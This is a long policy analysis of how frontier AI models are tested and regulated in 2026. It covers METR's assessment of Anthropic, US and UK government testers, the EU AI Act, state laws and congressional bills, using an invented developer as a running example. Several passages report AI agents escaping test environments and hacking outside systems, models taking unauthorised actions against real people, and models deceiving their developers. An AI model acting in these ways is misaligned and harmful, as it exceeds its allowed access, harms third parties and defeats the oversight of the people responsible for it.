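METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number. If that number is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without using AI.

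In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR also noted that its own main measure might exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

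Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had seen no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and its view had changed several times, and without the analysis readers can't judge whether it was right.

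ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He still thought they were right, because publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because if rapid progress is dangerous, instructions for speeding it up are too. But Anthropic would have wanted to hide them anyway, because they are valuable to its competitors.

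METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up and that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also had the right to tell readers when a finding depended heavily on hidden evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

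So the public got METR's verdict but has to trust METR for much of the reasoning. The narrower redaction rights in the October agreement might not have changed this, because Amodei's September proposal also allows companies to remove commercially sensitive information. A second evaluator with the same access could check the hidden evidence and report whether it agrees with METR.

### Access and money

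The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't have the usual reason to please a client. But developers give METR free use of their models, and an evaluator might soften a report to keep that access, because without it there would be little left to evaluate.

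METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and had deeper access by August. But this is one evaluator's experience with a company that says it wants outside scrutiny. A company with something to hide could end such an arrangement or never start one.

Donors can influence an evaluator too, probably in the other direction, since people who fund work on AI risk tend to think the risk is serious. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures would help, but they wouldn't require developers to give evaluators access to their models.

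### Too few people

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says. A team that small would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and would miss anything it didn't have time to read. Krell works for a security firm, but METR's staff numbers support his point. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36, which might have been METR's entire staff in January.

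A small team can still be useful if it chooses its targets well, as METR showed with one person in three weeks, because it can find a problem by looking in only one of the right places. But six people can't show that a company has no serious problems, because they would have to look almost everywhere. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to expand the supply of evaluators, and suggest combining several organisations in one team. In the meantime, evaluators inside companies will have less time for pre-release tests.

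### State secrets and trade secrets

Some tests require knowledge that governments keep secret. An evaluator without a security clearance can't check a model against the classified hacking threshold in the US executive order, or compare its advice on nuclear weapons with a classified design. Governments could clear a few evaluators, but they might be unable to publish what they learned, which would remove one of the main advantages of using outsiders. The objection matters much less for the subjects of the two pilots, since an evaluator doesn't need a clearance to find out, for example, whether a company notices when its agents misbehave.

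Companies worry more about their own secrets. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes nobody got sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

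Working on site reduces this risk, because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave the files there. It is harder to control what they remember. A waiting period before they can join a competitor would help, and could make an evaluator a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

Outside testing also carries a legal risk, because an evaluator's findings could end up in a lawsuit. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that let evaluators in face this risk. Making assessments compulsory would remove that unfairness, and Illinois already requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit.

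### How this view divides the five duties

Independent evaluators would run the most important tests, though developers would continue to test during training. The standard evaluators would apply is less settled. Auditors now have to judge a company mainly against its own promises. Brundage and colleagues propose that the body that audits the auditors should write standards for their work, and that government should give those standards final approval.

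The developer would still decide whether to release the model. Evaluators could take a serious concern to the board and publish a critical report, which might embarrass the company into waiting, but they couldn't force it to. Supporters who want a binding decision therefore also need a law.

Donors fund METR's work today, and developers give it free access to their models, but nobody has yet shown how to pay for many more evaluators while keeping them independent. The developer would still be responsible for harm. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. It is still unclear how much a careless evaluator should owe the victims of a danger it missed.

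## The view that government experts should test models by agreement with developers

Under this view, government experts test models that developers agree to hand over before release. The experts report what they find, and the developers still decide what to do about it. Government experts do the testing because some tests depend on secrets that governments won't share with independent evaluators.

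### The case for government testers

Officials with security clearances can check a model's advice on nuclear weapons against real designs. Intelligence agencies also know about unpublished software flaws and attack methods, which helps them judge how dangerous a model's hacking is.

Officials also answer to elected politicians, who can question them in public and cut their budgets, whereas an evaluator like METR answers to its board and donors. And a government can run the same test on rival companies' models, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, without wanting a contract from any of the companies.

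Voluntary testing can also start quickly. The American institute signed its first two agreements about nine months after its founding, while Congress is still debating bills that would make testing compulsory.

### How CAISI works

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Meta was not among these five developers.

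Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. NIST noted that CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May, some of them of models that were still unreleased.

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Other agencies therefore hold most of the secret knowledge that justifies government testing, so CAISI's usefulness depends on how well they cooperate. The centre concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI needed no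 agreement to test GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published the model's parameters.

The page has that long title because CAISI is now officially CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that in late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications.

The centre's budget is very small for the job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times the US centre's annual budget.

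CAISI also has no statute of its own, so any commerce secretary can rewrite its mission or close it. Trump revoked the executive order behind it in his first week back in office, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rewrote its mission in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

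The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for testing. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold for designating a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, decides which models receive that designation after consulting other officials.

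If Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, took part, the process would go roughly like this:

1. While Heron is still under development, Larkfield asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, Larkfield gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Larkfield and the government together choose those partners, which might include a bank or a power company that needs to fix its software.
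4. Larkfield decides when to release Heron more widely.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which can come long before general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24 and to its partners on April 7, so a full 30-day review would have had to begin by March 8, only 12 days after staff got access. The wording doesn't cover developers that skip partners and release directly to the public.

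Section 3 also says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block their release. The order largely gave them that kind of access.

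The order sets no pass mark. Crossing the threshold shows that a model is good at hacking, which is as much a reason to give it to defenders as to delay it. The order also doesn't require developers to fix anything the testers find. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. Their colleague Theo Bearman wanted the framework to say how companies must act on the findings before releasing a model further. He also wanted agencies to have enough staff to use all 30 days, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in short test periods.

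### What is public about the August framework

The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then briefed a wider group of companies at the White House on August 4.

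Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit which employees could use it.

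Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the last rule to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some access to their model. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which many other proposals overlook. It would also give developers a strong reason not to join, because a month without their best model could slow their research.

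Nolan also reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible and that several parts of the administration would run the reviews. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear who can become a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. The White House had still not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

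### The British institute

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI but no more power. The British government allotted it £240 million in 2025, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, enough to fund it for more than three and a half years at its present budget. It can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, calls "trusted relationships".

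The institute's published work, such as its tests of Mythos Preview, helps to explain why developers cooperate. A developer whose model does well gets a more believable endorsement than it could write itself. The institute has also published its own failures, including 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its tests.

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
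|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About £66 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Main subjects | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Hacking, biological misuse, safeguards, alignment |
| Publication of results | Stopped by August 2026 | Continues |

### Which government tests first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model",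 according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

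The institute has since regained some access to Anthropic's models. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, and published findings in December. This is compatible with the American request, which was about who tests models first. The change may therefore have reduced the institute's time with each model more than its access, although one model is little evidence of a lasting arrangement.

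There is a reasonable argument for letting American agencies test first. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, every additional organisation with access is another place from which it could leak. But British hospitals run much of the same software, and the British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders". The arrangement also puts UK AISI second, although it is better funded. If Larkfield gave American agencies 30 days with Heron and planned to launch it 10 days later, UK AISI would have only those 10 days to find whatever the Americans had missed. Testing in parallel would give both the full 40 days, but would somewhat increase the risk of a leak.

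*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that treating access to AI as a security matter leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Mythos 5.1 is already an example of exclusion.

### One agency with two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process can notice.

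The order's text is less clear than this suggests. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and "such a determination" by the NSA director could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. But all the officials involved work for the same president, so sharing the job among them wouldn't provide an outside check.

The Federation proposes to fix this by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and restrictions on outside work in their contracts keep them financially independent of developers. But they depend on funding from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes, but might hesitate to challenge a decision the Pentagon badly wanted.

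A mistaken designation also does limited harm while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer that thinks the NSA is wrong can decline to hand over its model. If Congress made the review compulsory, separating the two roles would matter much more.

### Secrecy

According to Nolan, the advocacy group ARI called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish it. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects from the opposite direction to ARI, because he sees a "de facto licensing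 regime" developing in secret.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that a published hacking benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. This is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know how long reviews take, which companies take part or how the government chooses trusted partners. The Federation suggests that NIST publish criteria for partners, which would reveal nothing about the tests.

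Secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments for using government testers, which is that voters can hold officials to account. Voters can't do that if the process is hidden from them. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in the House, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Risks other than hacking

A model that is bad at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall below the order's threshold. Bearman wants the designation to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the ability to speed up AI research. CAISI's agreements fill part of this gap, because its remit includes biological and chemical weapons. But that work has no equivalent of the classified threshold, so no particular result leads to a 30-day review.

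The focus on hacking is easier to defend as a starting point than as a permanent rule. Mythos Preview had just shown that the danger was real, and agencies could respond by patching software. It is much less obvious what the Treasury could do in 30 days about a model that tends to deceive its developer. CAISI doesn't list such deception among its examples of risks, but UK AISI tests for it.

The scheme may also miss models that developers keep for themselves. The order allows a developer to submit a model still under development, but a company that never intends to release a model has little reason to disclose it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and wants the rules to cover any system that reaches the order's threshold, whatever its stage of development.

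### Political pressure on the testers

In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why.

In October, news broke that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that they would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office had asked developers to let American agencies test models before UK AISI did. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry.

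Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. That is possible, and more influence would help, because testing is of little use if nobody reads the reports. A White House official said the change was made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But the centre's independence was at risk before the move, because its mission includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards as well as testing American models for danger. Reporting a bad result for a leading American model could make that dominance harder to achieve.

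Regular publication is probably the best protection, since outsiders would notice if a centre's reports suddenly went from critical to favourable. Without it, readers can't tell whether the centre found nothing worrying or officials told it to keep quiet.

### The freedom to decline

A developer can refuse to take part or withdraw when it expects a bad result. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that participation in the American framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." Agreements are therefore weakest for the developers a tester would most like to examine, those that are careless or outside American influence. CAISI can test such a developer's open-weight models without an agreement, but only after release.

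Large American companies have stronger reasons to cooperate. The government buys their products, controls their exports and may soon regulate them, so a request to limit a release can work almost as well as an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government made such a request for GPT-5.6 in June, and that OpenAI agreed to a limited rollout, although Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

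But informal pressure gives developers less protection than a law would. A statute would define what the government may ask for and let a company appeal. A source told Axios that Anthropic had explicit approval to deploy Claude Fable 5 before the government restricted it that same month. Cooperating with the testers did not get the company a decision it could rely on.

The September accord, in which companies promised to hire their own auditors, also leaves the role of government testing unclear. It does not name a federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has said that officials should be able to verify companies' claims and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he told CNBC, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*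 reports. His plan would need more testers than $10 million a year can pay for. The task force has until about the beginning of February 2027 to make recommendations.

### Who would do what

Government experts would run the tests that need secret knowledge, and developers would keep doing the rest. The NSA's threshold determines which models deserve a closer look, but not how safe a model must be, so developers would still set that standard in their safety frameworks. They would also still decide whether to release a model, though a request from the White House might be hard to refuse.

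Taxpayers would pay the testers, while developers would bear the cost of any delay. Public funding would free the testers from depending on developers for their next contract, but it would leave their budget to politicians who may not like the results.

The developer would remain responsible for harm, and Kupor points to existing product-liability law to enforce this. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so if agencies tested Heron for 30 days and missed a flaw that later shut down a hospital, the hospital could not use the order to sue them. If the hospital sued Larkfield instead, Larkfield would probably tell the court that government experts had examined Heron and raised no objection.

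## The view that the law should require testing and let a regulator block release

No federal law punishes a developer that refuses to let CAISI or METR test a model, or that breaks the White House accord. Some legislators want to require developers to test their models or let others test them, and to allow a public official to block the release of a dangerous model.

### The case for a legal duty

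A law requiring testing would also apply to companies that make no voluntary commitments. ARI and its co-signatories told the Senate in September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

Supporters also want someone accountable to be able to block a release. If Larkfield's chief executive decides to release Heron, the people it might harm have no say. If a regulator had the power to block the release, those people could vote against the politicians who appointed a bad regulator, and Larkfield could challenge an unfair refusal in court. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

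Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. The comparison shows that Congress can wait too long, but it is weaker support for testing before release, because many of the harms people blame on social media appeared only after years of use.

Some developers now accept a government veto. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block models that independent testing shows to be unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). President Trump is a bigger obstacle than the developers because, as AP puts it, he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

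### The comparison with drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays for the trials and gives the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's doctors and statisticians check the evidence and decide whether to approve the drug. The FDA seldom runs trials itself, so it can regulate an industry that employs far more scientists than it does. A regulator of frontier AI could work the same way, with developers or independent evaluators running the tests and officials judging the results.

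The history of drug approval also shows why it matters whether a company can sell a product when the regulator misses its deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a company could sell a new drug.

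The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and researchers can count how many patients recover in a trial. Heron has no single use, so no one trial can settle whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Criminals also look for ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a drug's side effects involve no such adversary. And an approved drug stays the same, while a developer may change a model or give it new tools within weeks.

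Drug trials often take years, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. So although the FDA is a useful guide to who should do what, a review of an AI model would need to be shorter.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires testing. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

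The Act lets developers run these tests themselves. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as one way to comply, asks for more. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models too, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked for evaluators early and could not find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

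Evaluators are so scarce that a developer could search in good faith and find none. Signing is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law therefore makes testing compulsory, but a developer doesn't need a license from the Commission to release a model.

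The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, over agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such testing because of an exemption for research.

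The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the lawyers have a reasonable case. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents attacked real companies. But the Act defines that phrase as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its agents to get out of the test.

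The Commission has a better argument under the duty to reduce systemic risks, because the Act expressly includes risks from a model's development. Both companies also sell models in Europe, and poor containment of one model suggests that a company might contain others poorly. If the lawyers are right, however, the Act would barely apply to some of the worst accidents so far.

### What the three state laws require

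California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None sets a test that models must pass or creates a regulator that approves releases.

**California's SB 53**, a disclosure law, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1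 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the state some power to check it. That evidence can support better laws later.

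This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which tests work. But the state can verify only what it has the staff and information to check, and the report says that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. A company can also learn from its own tests that a model is dangerous, disclose this accurately and release the model anyway, unless its framework forbids the release.

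**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with language copied from SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, and the final law leaves out the ban. Like SB 53, it is mainly a disclosure law, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

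**Illinois's SB 315**, which legislators passed in May 2026, adds a yearly outside audit. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called it the strongest American framework to date. An audit is stricter than disclosure, but the auditor doesn't have to test any models.

California may soon go further. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed measures including emergency shutdown orders and continuous oversight by independent evaluators. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet and that the legislature returns on December 7. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the proposals.

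### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would give the Commerce Department power over releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat), with Jay Obernolte (Republican) on the July version | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
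| Stage | Introduced in July, revised outline in November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the developer, within federal minimum requirements | A new Commerce Department regulator | The government |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
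| Timing | Frameworks and audits after a year, independent assessment later | Approval before each release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes, since the November revision | Yes | Yes |

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, also aims to set mandatory requirements. It was introduced on September 18, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

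MONITOR is a true licensing law. SAFE comes close, since a model would have to meet government standards and evaluators would test it before the company used it internally or released it. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves most decisions with the developer. The independent organisations would judge whether a company's precautions are "acceptable", which the Act defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Larkfield convinced its assessor that Heron would speed up cancer research, its precautions could be judged acceptable despite a higher chance of a disaster, including for people who never agreed to take that risk.

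The July version also barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. On November 19 Trahan replaced the ban with a federal minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

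OpenAI had wanted something closer to the July text. In June it proposed writing the state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national rule would be easier to follow, but it would stop California from passing stronger rules if the federal law is weak, and California has so far moved faster than Congress.

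Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed another combination, in which the government could block unsafe models but federal law would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and that the senators disagreed over who should run the tests. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that the senators appeared far from a deal by October.

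At one extreme, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but wouldn't require any test beforehand. At the other, Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require federal approval of each high-risk system and of the company itself. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan is still an outline and doesn't define "AI company".

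### Heron under two of the bills

Suppose the July text of FRONTIER becomes law on March 1, 2027. Over the previous three years, Larkfield has earned more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion on AI development, so it counts as a "very large" developer. Heron took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

1. By August 28, 2027, a new Under Secretary of Commerce must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing independent assessors.
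2. By March 1, 2028, Larkfield must publish a framework and hire an auditor to check that it follows it.
3. One year after the first available assessor gets a licence, Larkfield must have hired an assessor to judge whether its precautions are good enough. If that licence comes on December 1, 2027, the duty begins on December 1, 2028.
4. If the assessor finds that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend Heron.

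If the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor a year late, the third step also starts a year late, and it never starts if no assessor is licensed. Without that step, Larkfield would still need a framework and a yearly audit, but it could release Heron without anyone outside the company judging whether its precautions were adequate.

The emergency power also defaults to release if officials do nothing. A provisional order lasts 45 days, so if the Secretary suspended Heron on June 1 and did not issue a final order by July 16, Larkfield could put it back on sale. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. These limits protect Larkfield from an official who suspends Heron on thin evidence and then forgets about it, but they could also let a dangerous model return to sale because an official was distracted.

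MONITOR would reverse this by requiring Larkfield to get approval before release. If the regulator were three months late, Heron would wait three months, unless the law treated silence as approval. In the earlier example, releasing Heron two months early was worth $300 million to Larkfield. At that rate, a three-month delay would cost it $450 million, even if Heron were safe.

Whether a regulator's silence should count as permission depends on the stage. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A law on frontier AI could similarly let a developer give a model to a few vetted partners if the regulator didn't object, but require approval for general release or for publishing an open-weight model. The regulator's mistakes would then do less harm in the early stage, and the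 developer could still make some use of the model while it waited for approval.

### Laws take too long

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling Congress "a frustratingly slow process". Obernolte's June draft ran to 269 pages and might have gone to eight committees, so he and Trahan split it up. By mid-September, 11 of the resulting bills had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor. FRONTIER went to a different committee and had not yet had a hearing.

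Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats will not have that many seats even after the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for a bill, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor.

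Once passed, a law would need time to take effect. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE's 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

Supporters can reply that the emergency powers would begin almost immediately, and that states can fill part of the gap. SB 53, for example, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. This makes it important not to cancel state laws too early. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Congress's slowness is also a reason to start now, because Congress would be just as slow after a disaster.

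### Fixed thresholds go out of date

Developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose Larkfield finds a way to train Heron's successor with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model is more dangerous than Heron but falls below the American threshold.

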